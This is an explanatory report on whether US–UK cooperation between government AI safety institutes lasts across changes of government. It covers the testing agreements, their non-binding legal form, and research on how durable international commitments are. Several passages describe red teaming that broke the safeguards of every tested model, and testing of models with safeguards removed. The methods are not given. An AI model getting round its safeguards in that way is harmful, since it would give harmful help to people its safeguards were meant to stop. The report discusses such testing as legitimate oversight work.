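# How durable bilateral AI safety testing cooperation is across changes of government

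## What are AI safety institutes, and what would it mean for their cooperation to last?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, mainly to find out whether they could help someone do serious harm. It reports its findings to its own government and usually to the company that built the model. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others followed. Several institutes have since agreed in pairs to test models together, share findings and exchange staff. These agreements are recent and mostly not legally binding, so it is still fairly unclear whether the work will continue when the people in charge change. The US–UK pairing is the oldest and has already been tested by three changes of government.

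Both institutes have changed their names, the American one twice, so "the UK institute" and "the US institute" are the safer labels.

### What an institute does with a model

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or what a determined user can get it to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, describes four kinds. Automated tests give the model large sets of questions or tasks, and a second model often marks the answers against an expert's rubric. Agent evaluations give the model software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get harmful help from the model or bypass its safeguards. Uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have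 only existing tools, such as internet search.

In the institute's ideal scheme, which it had not yet put into practice, automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers do a week or two of manual work, followed by full red teaming or human studies that can take several weeks. A few extra days of access therefore matter a lot to testers. Agent evaluations can produce quite concrete results. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the UK institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

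Testing a model before release lets the developer strengthen its safeguards first, and the government learns of a new capability before criminals can use it. Institutes also want to test versions the public won't get. Developers frequently give the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US institute's parent body. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about how much it could help someone who found a way round the refusal. By December 2025 the UK institute had tested more than 30 leading models and had broken the safeguards of every one, although this took its testers 40 times longer than two years before, according to MLex's summary of its findings, *AI capabilities improving fast,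 models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

This testing is not licensing. The AI Security Institute has written that its tests are not "government safety certificates", and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. Developers decide whether to give the institutes access to their models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the US institute's first formal access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements covered major new models before and after release. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations.

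One institute can test a developer's model and share the results with a partner institute, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before releasing the model in June 2024, Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, gave the UK institute a near-final version. The UK institute evaluated it and passed the results to the US institute.

Four months later, Anthropic gave an upgraded version of the same model to both institutes this time. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" of biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the strength of safeguards, with the findings going to Anthropic before the public release on 22 October. The June exercise was an exchange of results, but this was a joint test, meaning an evaluation that two institutes plan or carry out together.

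The cyber results give some idea of what a second tester adds. The US institute used 40 public challenges, and the new model solved 32.5% of them against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. The UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 of its own private ones, and at the "apprentice" level the new model solved 36% against 29%. The UK results therefore suggest some progress that the US results alone would not. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, so neither result should carry much weight by itself, which is a decent argument for running both sets of tests.

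### Why two institutes would work together, and why they are not equals

People who can do this work are scarce. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts it requires could easily earn more in the private sector. Two institutes that divide the work or borrow each other's tests can get more done with the few experts they have. Shared methods also make results comparable. When the two governments signed their 2024 memorandum of understanding (a written statement of intentions, normally not binding), US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the institutes would stay "aligned and coordinated" as they developed tests and guidelines (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). This probably helps developers too,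 since two unrelated sets of government tests are hard to fit into the weeks before a launch.

Testers also need secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a computer attack would matter, they have to know what real attackers can already do, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The US institute works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on its evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's page under its newest name. The UK's AI Security Institute lists Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director. Private testing firms can hardly match this access to secret information, and two allied governments can at least consider pooling what they have.

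The UK institute has much more money and staff than the US institute. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US institute has had $10 million a year for three fiscal years running, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) put the British budget at "almost six times" the American one, because it added this year's share of a government technology loan to the US figure, bringing it to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 to $90 million, so the two articles differ only on what to count as US funding. Transformer also gave the UK institute more than three times the staff. In October 2026 the British government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain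 pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Neither institute can block the release of an AI model. The US institute sits inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and no company or federal agency is legally required to follow its advice. The UK institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when responsibility for it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The US institute has also been moving closer to the centre of government, but less formally. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report in The Information. In November the Associated Press reported that the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White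 House office.

Britain has the larger budget but not the stronger position, because most of the leading developers are American. These include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. The US government can put legal pressure on these firms, as it did in June 2026 when it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The British government has no comparable power, but it can offer skilled testing. Transformer noted that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from the US institute. If cooperation ended, the Americans would lose some good testing, but the British could have very little to test before release. Anthropic already withheld its new Claude Mythos 5.1 from them in September 2026, as Ticong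 (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Three changes of government and five names

A change of government here means a new head of government, whether or not the governing party changes too.

| From | Washington | London | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
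| 5 July 2024 | Biden | Keir Starmer (Labour) | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump (Republican) | Starmer | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| 14 February 2025 | Trump | Starmer | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | Trump | Starmer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AI Security Institute |
| 20 July 2026 | Trump | Andy Burnham (Labour) | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
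| Autumn 2026, to December | Trump | Burnham | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | AI Security Institute |

Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* covers the American institute's renaming in June 2025, which came with a new list of tasks. The institute's latest name followed an executive order of late September 2026 that required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the order.

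Burnham became prime minister on Monday 20 July 2026, when King Charles asked him to form a government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andy Burnham becomes the U.K.'s seventh prime minister in a decade* (2026). Labour had made him its leader the Friday before, and there was no general election. Although the same party stayed in power, the handover brought a major administrative change. Two days after he took office, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that other departments would take over the work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose minister had signed the 2024 memorandum with the Americans. The change of party in 2024 had left that department in place.

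### Five levels of durability

Whether the cooperation has lasted depends on which of its five levels one examines, and each level requires its own evidence.

1. The text stands. Neither government has withdrawn from the agreement, let it lapse, or replaced it with one that leaves out the testing. A notice of termination would show that this level had failed, and a new document repeating the commitment would be good evidence that it held. A missing web page proves little. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, yet two of Transformer's sources said in July that the US institute was still testing models.

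2. Both institutes exist and have funding. Budgets, staff numbers and official lists of tasks are the things to check. A new name is not a failure. An institute that kept its name but lost its testers would be one.

3. The institutes exchange information and staff. This covers secondments, visits, shared results and common software, and it is the hardest level to observe, because most of it happens in calls and secure rooms. A developer sometimes mentions it, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A few quiet months mean little, whereas officials on either side saying that the calls had stopped would mean a great deal.

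4. The institutes run joint tests. The best evidence is a report under both names, like the one of November 2024. If each institute happens to test the same model in the same month, that does not count. Nor is the lack of a recent joint report strong evidence of failure, since the administration stopped the US institute from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, by Transformer's account.

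5. The institutes have access to unreleased models. Outsiders can follow this level fairly well, because developers often name their outside testers in the document they publish with a new model. It fails when an institute that used to see a company's major models early has to wait for the public release. It can also wear thin without failing: a few days with the ordinary version of a model is much less than several weeks with the safeguards off.

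Each of these levels can last without the one before it or the one after it. Cancelling a non-binding memorandum causes a diplomatic row, while ignoring it has almost no consequences, so a government that has lost interest will probably leave the memorandum in place and let the work stop. An intact agreement is therefore weak evidence that testing continues.

Work can also continue without a bilateral agreement. The AI Security Institute says it tested a leading model before release, in time for the Chancellor to mention it in the March 2024 Budget, some weeks before Britain and the United States signed their memorandum. It relied on what companies had agreed to at Bletchley. Officials who trust their counterparts at institutes abroad may also share findings without being obliged to, though this may stop when one of them changes jobs.

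## What do the US–UK testing agreements say, and what do they oblige anyone to do?

Britain and the United States set out plans for joint testing in a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, and again in one passage of a much wider technology deal in September 2025. As far as outsiders can tell, neither document legally binds either government. No AI company signed them, so each country's institute needs separate agreements with developers to get access to their models.

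### The memorandum of 1 April 2024

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. Its full text does not appear to be public. The next day, the UK government published a short note, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), which "summarises key elements", and its web page shows no update since. According to the US Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the partnership would take effect immediately. These documents do not show how long the two governments meant the memorandum to last, how either can end it, or whether it has a clause on legal force.

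The British note lists five activities. The broadest is a shared approach to model evaluations, including the methods, infrastructure and processes behind them. This probably matters most to the testers, since two institutes with incompatible software can't easily run each other's tests. But the note sets no date or finishing point for it, so it would be hard to show that either side had failed to do it.

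The promise of a joint test is much more concrete. The institutes intend to perform "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model", the only activity with a number attached. This is also quite modest, because they could test a public model without asking a developer for special access, and a single test would be enough. The joint test they reported in November 2024 was more ambitious. Anthropic had not yet released the model when they tested it, so on a strict reading this was not the promised test.

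The institutes also intend to do technical research together, partly to advance scientific knowledge of frontier models and partly for "sociotechnical policy alignment", which seems to mean keeping the two countries' approaches to AI safety consistent. They intend only to "explore personnel exchanges", which officials could do by holding one meeting about secondments and deciding against them.

Finally, the institutes intend to share information across the breadth of their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Secrecy laws would limit sharing anyway, but the reference to contracts means developers can limit it too. If a company lets the UK institute test a model on condition that the results stay in the UK, the memorandum gives the institute no grounds for sending them to its US counterpart. A company can therefore narrow the broadest promise in the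 document without either government breaking it.

The two governments also plan similar partnerships with other countries and joint work on international standards. The note contains nothing about money or access to unreleased models.

### What "intend to" commits a government to

The words "intend to" introduce all five activities. Government lawyers choose such wording on purpose. *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* (Hill, 2024), a presentation by a treaty lawyer who advises the British Foreign Office, lists the non-binding equivalents of treaty terms: "participants" for "parties", "commitments" for "obligations", "will" for "shall", and "comes into operation" for "enters into force". Hill also advises writing the provisions of a non-binding document as expressions of intent. A document's title is a less reliable guide to whether it is binding, because some states also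 call binding documents memoranda of understanding.

"Intend to" is even weaker than "will". If the wording is "the institutes will share information", someone can point out a year later that they haven't. "The institutes intend to share information" describes only their intention on the day of signing, so it remains true even if they never share anything. A government that signed without that intention would have misled its partner, but one that changes its mind later has not broken the agreement. The partner can do little more than complain. Hill recommended keeping binding arbitration out of such documents and leaving disputes to consultation or negotiation.

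The difference between a treaty and a statement of intent matters a lot when governments change. A treaty's duties pass to the next government, but a new minister can fairly say that they never shared the old minister's intentions. A signed statement of intent still has some practical use, because a civil servant who wants to send test results abroad can point to a minister's signature and will probably get permission more easily than someone without one.

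### The Technology Prosperity Deal

President Trump and Prime Minister Starmer signed the second document at Chequers on 18 September 2025. Unlike the first, it is public in full; the White House published it as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. It covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology, with shorter passages on topics such as 6G networks. The two institutes appear in the last of eight bullet points on AI.

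| Published summary, April 2024 | Institute passage, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| A shared approach to model evaluations | Working towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards for AI models |
| At least one joint test on a publicly accessible model | No equivalent |
| Joint technical research on AI safety | Improving understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities |
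| Exploring personnel exchanges | Exchanging talent between the institutes |
| Sharing information across the breadth of their activities | No equivalent |
| Similar partnerships with other countries | No equivalent |

The commitment to staff exchanges is slightly stronger in the 2025 deal, which drops the word "explore". The deal also drops the joint test and the general promise to share information, although the two institutes could hardly improve their understanding of advanced models together without sharing some information. The institutes' purpose changed from working on AI safety in 2024 to "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" in 2025. The word "safety" appears in the part of the deal about nuclear energy, but not in the part about AI.

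The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* describes the deal as one that "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership. "Refocuses" is fair, but "strengthens" is harder to defend from the deal's wording. More senior officials did sign it, though. A president and a prime minister signed this deal, whereas two cabinet ministers had signed the first document.

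On an ordinary reading, the 2024 memorandum continues alongside the deal, including its joint test and information sharing, because under one clause nothing in the deal is meant to "alter or affect any existing agreements" between the two governments. That clause might protect only binding agreements, since Hill's table treats "agreement" as a treaty word and gives "arrangement" as the non-binding equivalent. This probably makes little difference, because nothing in the deal cancels the memorandum either. The more likely danger is that officials treat the newer, narrower text as the current list of tasks and gradually neglect the older one.

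The deal creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend money, so the institutes have to pay for any joint work out of their own budgets. The two governments can change the text by a joint written decision, and either can end the deal by written notice. If they can't agree on an end date, the deal is expected to end 180 days after the notice arrives, which is close to the six months in Hill's sample clauses. A treaty's duties stay in force until the notice period runs out, but this deal has no binding duties, so a government could stop cooperating on the day it gave notice, or without giving notice at all.

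The governments also intend to set up a working group of ministers within six months of the deal taking effect, and to hold formal talks on progress within twelve months and every year after that. This could be quite valuable for the institutes, because it would give ministers a regular occasion to ask what the partnership had produced. The published summary of the 2024 memorandum includes no similar timetable.

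But both periods start only when the deal takes effect, which is to happen "alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade arrangement whose general terms Trump and Starmer announced in May 2025. The text does not define "substantive progress". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations*, the two governments have carried out parts of the trade arrangement, including an American cap of 10% on most additional tariffs on British goods, but other parts, such as an alternative to the steel and aluminium tariffs, are still outstanding. Either government can therefore argue that the condition has not been met and delay the AI testing provisions over a dispute about steel. Something similar happened within three months, when, according to *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (Fattahi, 2025), the United States suspended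 the deal over digital taxes, food standards and online regulation. The published summary of the 2024 memorandum contains no link to trade.

### Treaty, executive agreement or memorandum

The two governments could have made their agreements legally binding, through either a treaty or an executive agreement. Under American law, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement also binds the country internationally, but the president concludes it without that vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department looks for the authority to do so in an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. For non-binding documents, it has relied on Article II alone in every statement of legal authority it published up to July 2026.

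British law treats any binding written agreement with another state as a treaty. If the treaty needs ratification, the government must normally lay it before Parliament first, and each house then has 21 sitting days to object.

| | Treaty | Executive agreement (US only) | Non-binding memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it in the US | The president and two-thirds of senators present | The president, sometimes under a statute or earlier treaty | The president or officials |
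| Who approves it in the UK | Ministers, after Parliament has had time to object | British law treats it as a treaty | Ministers |
| Who can end it | Usually the president or British ministers, within the treaty's terms | Usually the president, within its terms | Either government, at any time |
| What Congress receives | The text, for the Senate's vote | The text, in a monthly report | The text, if the document "qualifies" |
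| What Parliament receives | The text, before ratification | The same as for a treaty | Whatever ministers choose to provide |

Ending a treaty is easier than making one. The US Constitution has no clause on ending treaties, and presidents have withdrawn from them without a Senate vote. British ministers can usually withdraw without Parliament's authority, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that they needed it to begin leaving the European Union, because leaving would change domestic law. A treaty on AI testing would therefore bind a new government until it gave notice and the notice period ended, but ending the treaty wouldn't necessarily require a vote in either legislature.

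The word "qualifies" in the table comes from the Case-Zablocki Act, a 1972 law that requires the State Department to send international agreements to Congress. Congress extended the law to some non-binding documents in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, a non-binding document qualifies if it could have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or most senior minority member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. The Department must also publish most qualifying texts within about four months. Qualifying documents include a June 2026 memorandum with Iran and a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI.

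The Technology Prosperity Deal, which a president signed, seems to pass the test easily. The 2024 memorandum is a less clear case. Raimondo and Donelan signed it six months after the Department began applying the new rules, so if officials thought it significant enough, Congress should have the full text and the public should be able to find it in the Department's files. Neither government's announcement mentions this. If the text were missing from those files, that would prove little, because the record has gaps. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, recommended that the Department make its reporting more timely and complete. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security law site, has also sued the Department over late and missing texts, and on 31 August 2026 a federal court allowed most of the case to proceed.

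A written request might be a simpler way to get the text of the 2024 memorandum. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used the written-request rule to ask for the administration's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the Secretary of State later handed over the diplomatic notes. But the law exempts non-binding documents made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. If those agencies took on more of the AI testing, the administration could rewrite the terms of cooperation with Britain and have no duty under this law to tell Congress.

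Parliament has even less information. Britain does not register memoranda of understanding with the United Nations or routinely publish them, according to the Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties*, a guide for barristers. In 2022 a House of Lords committee argued that the government should follow an older convention of openness. The Foreign Office replied that there had never been a convention of routinely publishing non-binding arrangements or submitting them to scrutiny, according to Hansard (2022), the official record of debates. Donelan did inform the Commons of the AI memorandum in a written statement on 16 April 2024, fifteen days after the signing. The statement, the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), repeated the five activities from the published note.

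Members of the Lords have complained about this more generally. In a March 2026 debate (Hansard, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, 2026), Lord Goldsmith objected that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance, and that the government can often choose the form. Lord Hannay called memoranda "the favourite" among the forms ministers use to avoid the scrutiny procedure. The government had promised to give Parliament "appropriate and timely information" about significant non-binding commitments, but Lord German replied that information is not scrutiny. Their objection is reasonable, but a treaty would not have given Parliament much control either. Goldsmith described the Commons' power to delay ratification as "more theoretical than real", because governments tend not to provide time for the debate.

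The lack of legislative scrutiny has mixed effects on the durability of AI testing cooperation. Ministers could sign the 2024 memorandum five months after announcing the institutes, and no later parliament or Congress has to renew it. But no legislator voted for it, so few have any reason to defend it or even notice if it lapses.

### The agreements that supply the models

Each institute needs its own arrangements with developers. The US institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves memoranda of understanding. In announcing them, NIST wrote that the US institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners" at the UK institute.

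On 5 May 2026 the US institute announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that the institute had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI. The new administration thus kept the previous one's agreements but changed their terms, without needing a vote. The agreements now support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the US government may take part.

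NIST's May announcement does not mention the UK institute. This doesn't show that the new terms exclude the British, since a press release may leave out details of the contract. The terms matter because the 2024 memorandum allows the institutes to share information only as far as their contracts permit. If the US institute accepted stricter confidentiality in the renegotiation, it reduced what it could share with the UK institute, even with the memorandum unchanged. Classified testing probably also reduces what it can share.

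White House officials told the institute to take that announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times that relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The administration was completing an executive order on AI at the time. Outsiders cannot read the terms of the agreements, and they can no longer rely on an official page to find out which companies have signed.

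No British law obliges a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so Britain still depends on developers' consent, as it did for its first tests after Bletchley. Donelan's statement to the UK Parliament described the institute as conducting the world's first government evaluations of advanced AI systems, but cited no legal power for them. A company that refused would lose some useful testing and some of the British government's goodwill, but would face no penalty.

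### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and October 2024

The two tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how the agreements work together. The UK institute tested the first version in June 2024, two months after the governments signed their memorandum, but the US institute had no formal agreement with Anthropic until 29 August. The US institute received the British results, as the memorandum's passage on information sharing would suggest, but did not test the model alongside the UK institute. The UK institute could not have passed the model on, because it belonged to Anthropic and only Anthropic could decide who else might use it.

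By the time of the joint test in October, the US institute had a contract with the developer. The memorandum between the governments had not changed, as far as anyone knows. The new contract fits the order of events well, but it may not be the whole explanation, since the US institute was small and perhaps not ready to test a model in June.

A joint test of an unreleased model therefore needs several permissions. The developer has to give the UK and US institutes access separately, and its terms with each have to allow them to compare results. The memorandum provides only the institutes' willingness to work together once they have these permissions, so a developer can prevent or end a joint test without anyone breaking an agreement between the governments. When Anthropic held Claude Mythos 5.1 back from the UK institute in September 2026, it did not breach any published term of the 2024 memorandum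 or the Technology Prosperity Deal. Anthropic had not signed either agreement, and neither includes a promise of access to unreleased models.

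## What does the record of other international agreements lead us to expect?

Neither of the US–UK documents is binding, so either government is free to drop the partnership. Researchers have studied how changes of leader affect treaties, military alliances, trade and votes at the United Nations, but not AI testing. Their results are fairly encouraging, because democracies mostly keep their commitments when a new leader arrives. But many of these studies measure only whether an agreement formally ended, which is the first of the five levels of durability.

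### How long American agreements last

The standard method for studying how long agreements last is survival analysis, which comes from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. It estimates the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agreement in force at the start of a year will end during that year. If one kind of agreement had a 5% chance of ending each year and another had a 15% chance, about 66% of the first kind would still be in force after eight years (0.95 to the eighth power), but only about 27% of the second. The method also uses data on agreements that have not ended. If the data stop in 2012, an agreement signed in 2010 and still in force has lasted at least two years, and leaving it out would make agreements look shorter-lived than they are.

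The same arithmetic shows that we can learn little about the 2024 memorandum's durability from its age. By December 2026 it was two years and eight months old. An agreement with a 5% yearly risk of ending has about an 87% chance of lasting that long, and one with a 15% risk still has about a 65% chance. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should now put about 57% on the lower one, up from 50%.

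*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) found that US treaties last significantly longer than executive agreements, the other kind of binding international agreement the United States makes. Nyarko applied survival analysis to the 7,966 agreements that appeared in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list, from 1982 to 2012, and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. The difference remained after accounting for the president, the subject, the partner country and whether different parties controlled the White House and Congress.

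He argues that this is because treaties are harder for a president to secure. Winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and favours, so presidents will mostly seek treaties for promises they mean to keep, and foreign governments can take the choice of a treaty as a sign of seriousness. Other scholars had expected the opposite. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, had argued that treaties were less reliable, partly because a president can withdraw from a treaty alone more easily than from an executive agreement that Congress has approved.

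The comparison is hard to interpret because governments choose the form of an agreement to suit its subject. A government may choose a treaty for an arrangement that it already expects to last, and we would then attribute to the treaty durability that it did not cause. Similarly, people who buy a house stay in it longer than people who rent, partly because people who plan to stay are more likely to buy. Controlling for broad subjects such as agriculture or defence removes only some of this problem, since each includes both lasting and temporary arrangements.

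Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, pressed this objection hardest. Many executive agreements end because the governments that made them wanted them to. The United States and Taiwan made four agreements on surplus American farm goods in about a decade, changing the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's data count agreements like these as short-lived, although the cooperation continued throughout. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 was also meant to be temporary. Brazil wanted to lock in its large export quota, while African producers expected their exports to grow, so they could agree only on a limited term. They renegotiated several times, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 agreement.

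Koremenos also drew on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with matters whose future was hard to predict, and much more likely to have an end date. She advises judging how long the cooperation lasts rather than how long any single text does. That seems right for AI testing, where the technology changes so fast that a good agreement from 2024 could be out of date by 2026. On this view, a second US–UK document after seventeen months is not a sign of weakness, as long as the testing continued.

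An agreement's long life can be a sign that it is weak. Koremenos noted that the United States may accept a treaty with no end date because the treaty is vague and requires little. A stated intention to "explore personnel exchanges" could last for decades for the same reason.

Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, made a related complaint about the official list. An agreement can drop off it because the other country left or because both sides replaced it with something better, and a partner can learn little about American reliability from either. Other agreements, which Swaine called "zombie pacts", stay on the list long after they have stopped mattering, and the 2024 memorandum could easily become one of them.

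Nyarko's finding about treaties is probably right, but it applies poorly to the AI institutes, since his data cover only binding agreements. Nobody could have run the same study on memoranda because, as *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) explained, the US government did not keep a central collection of them. There is therefore no reliable estimate of how long memoranda like the one the two governments signed tend to last.

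### What happens when a new leader has different supporters

Research on changes of leader is closer to the question. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examined alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001 to see which ones a member broke before the scheduled end date. It counted a change only when the new leader relied on different groups in society from the old one, for example when a party backed by trade unions replaced one backed by business. Such changes were associated with more broken alliances in non-democracies but had no effect on the chance of an early end in democracies.

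This result is surprising because democracies replace their leaders so often. Mattes (2023) gave two reasons for it in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview about her later work. A democratic leader needs the support of a large part of the population, perhaps half the voters, so one leader's supporters overlap a good deal with the next leader's. A military ruler may depend on a small group that shares nothing with the group before it. A democratic leader who wants a change also has to get past legislators, courts and officials. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, judges ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and South Africa is still a member.

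Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, repeated the test on alliances, votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were at least as steady as other states in the first three. In trade, however, a leader with new supporters brought more change in democracies as well. Mattes linked this to how visible trade is and how clearly it divides a country into winners and losers.

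Of the four areas, UN voting is the most like AI testing cooperation. The executive decides how to vote, the votes do not bind anyone, and few members of the public care about them. Alliances are less similar because they are often treaties and legislatures often have a say in them, which gives them protection that the memorandum lacks. Democracies' UN voting stayed steady across changes of government even without a treaty, which is moderately encouraging for the institutes' cooperation. But the Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025 ties that cooperation to a trade arrangement, which makes it more like trade, the one area where democracies do change course.

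By the definition in these studies, Keir Starmer's arrival in 2024 and Donald Trump's return in 2025 would both very likely count as changes of supporters, because each brought a different party into office. Andy Burnham's arrival in July 2026 probably would not, because he leads the same party as Starmer, so it is only a weak test of whether cooperation survives a change of government.

The old pattern may not hold for the American test. Mattes warned in 2023 that polarisation could weaken it, especially if a new government wants to undo whatever the last one did, regardless of anyone's interests. She thought Trump's first term had mostly fitted the theory. He complained about NATO but stayed in it, and Congress voted overwhelmingly to support NATO and stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. But he also left the Paris climate accord, the Iran nuclear deal and the Open Skies agreement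 on surveillance flights. The Senate had never approved the first two, but it had approved Open Skies, so legislative consent does not fully protect an agreement. AI testing has no bloc in Congress comparable to NATO's supporters, so if the new president had wanted to end it, officials would have been almost the only obstacle.

Alliances also end for reasons unrelated to elections. Leeds and Savun (2007), in *Terminating Alliances*, found that members break them when the alliance's value to them changes, and that this is less likely among democracies and in alliances linked to cooperation on other matters. A partner can therefore lose interest halfway through a leader's term, because of a new threat or a new source of strength. A single AI model can have the same effect by changing what a government thinks it has to protect. The finding on linked alliances also suggests that the link to trade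 can help testing last. A dispute about steel can hold up the testing, but a government that values the trade arrangement has one more reason to keep cooperating on testing.

### Punishing the leader and sparing the country

A change of leader can also repair cooperation. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith (2000) built a theory around a common diplomatic claim, that a government's quarrel is with another country's leader and not its people. If that is true, the government should stop punishing the country when that leader leaves office.

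The prisoners' dilemma is a simple model in which each of two countries can cooperate or cheat. Suppose a country gets 4 points if it cheats a cooperating partner, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both cheat and 1 if it cooperates and its partner cheats. In a single round, cheating scores higher whatever the other country does. If the game repeats, each country can threaten to stop cooperating permanently the first time the other cheats. A country that cheats then gains one point today (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). The threat works only if countries care enough about the future. Let d be the value today of a point in the next round, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cooperation holds if d is at least (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or one half.

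McGillivray and Smith then added leaders who value being in office and voters who can replace them. The partner refuses to deal with a leader who has cheated but will deal with the successor. This gives voters a reason to remove a leader who cheats, which deters leaders from cheating. If holding office is worth 10 points a round to a leader, d only has to reach 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.09, so even quite impatient leaders will cooperate. If the leader on either side is hard to remove, the requirement goes back to one half.

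The model also requires that voters lose no more by removing a leader than they gain from restored cooperation. That gain is one point a round, which adds up to 9 points over the future when d is 0.9. AI testing surely fails this requirement. Hardly any voter would notice if the institutes stopped sharing results, and nobody is going to replace a president over it, so the fear of losing office can't be what keeps the testing going.

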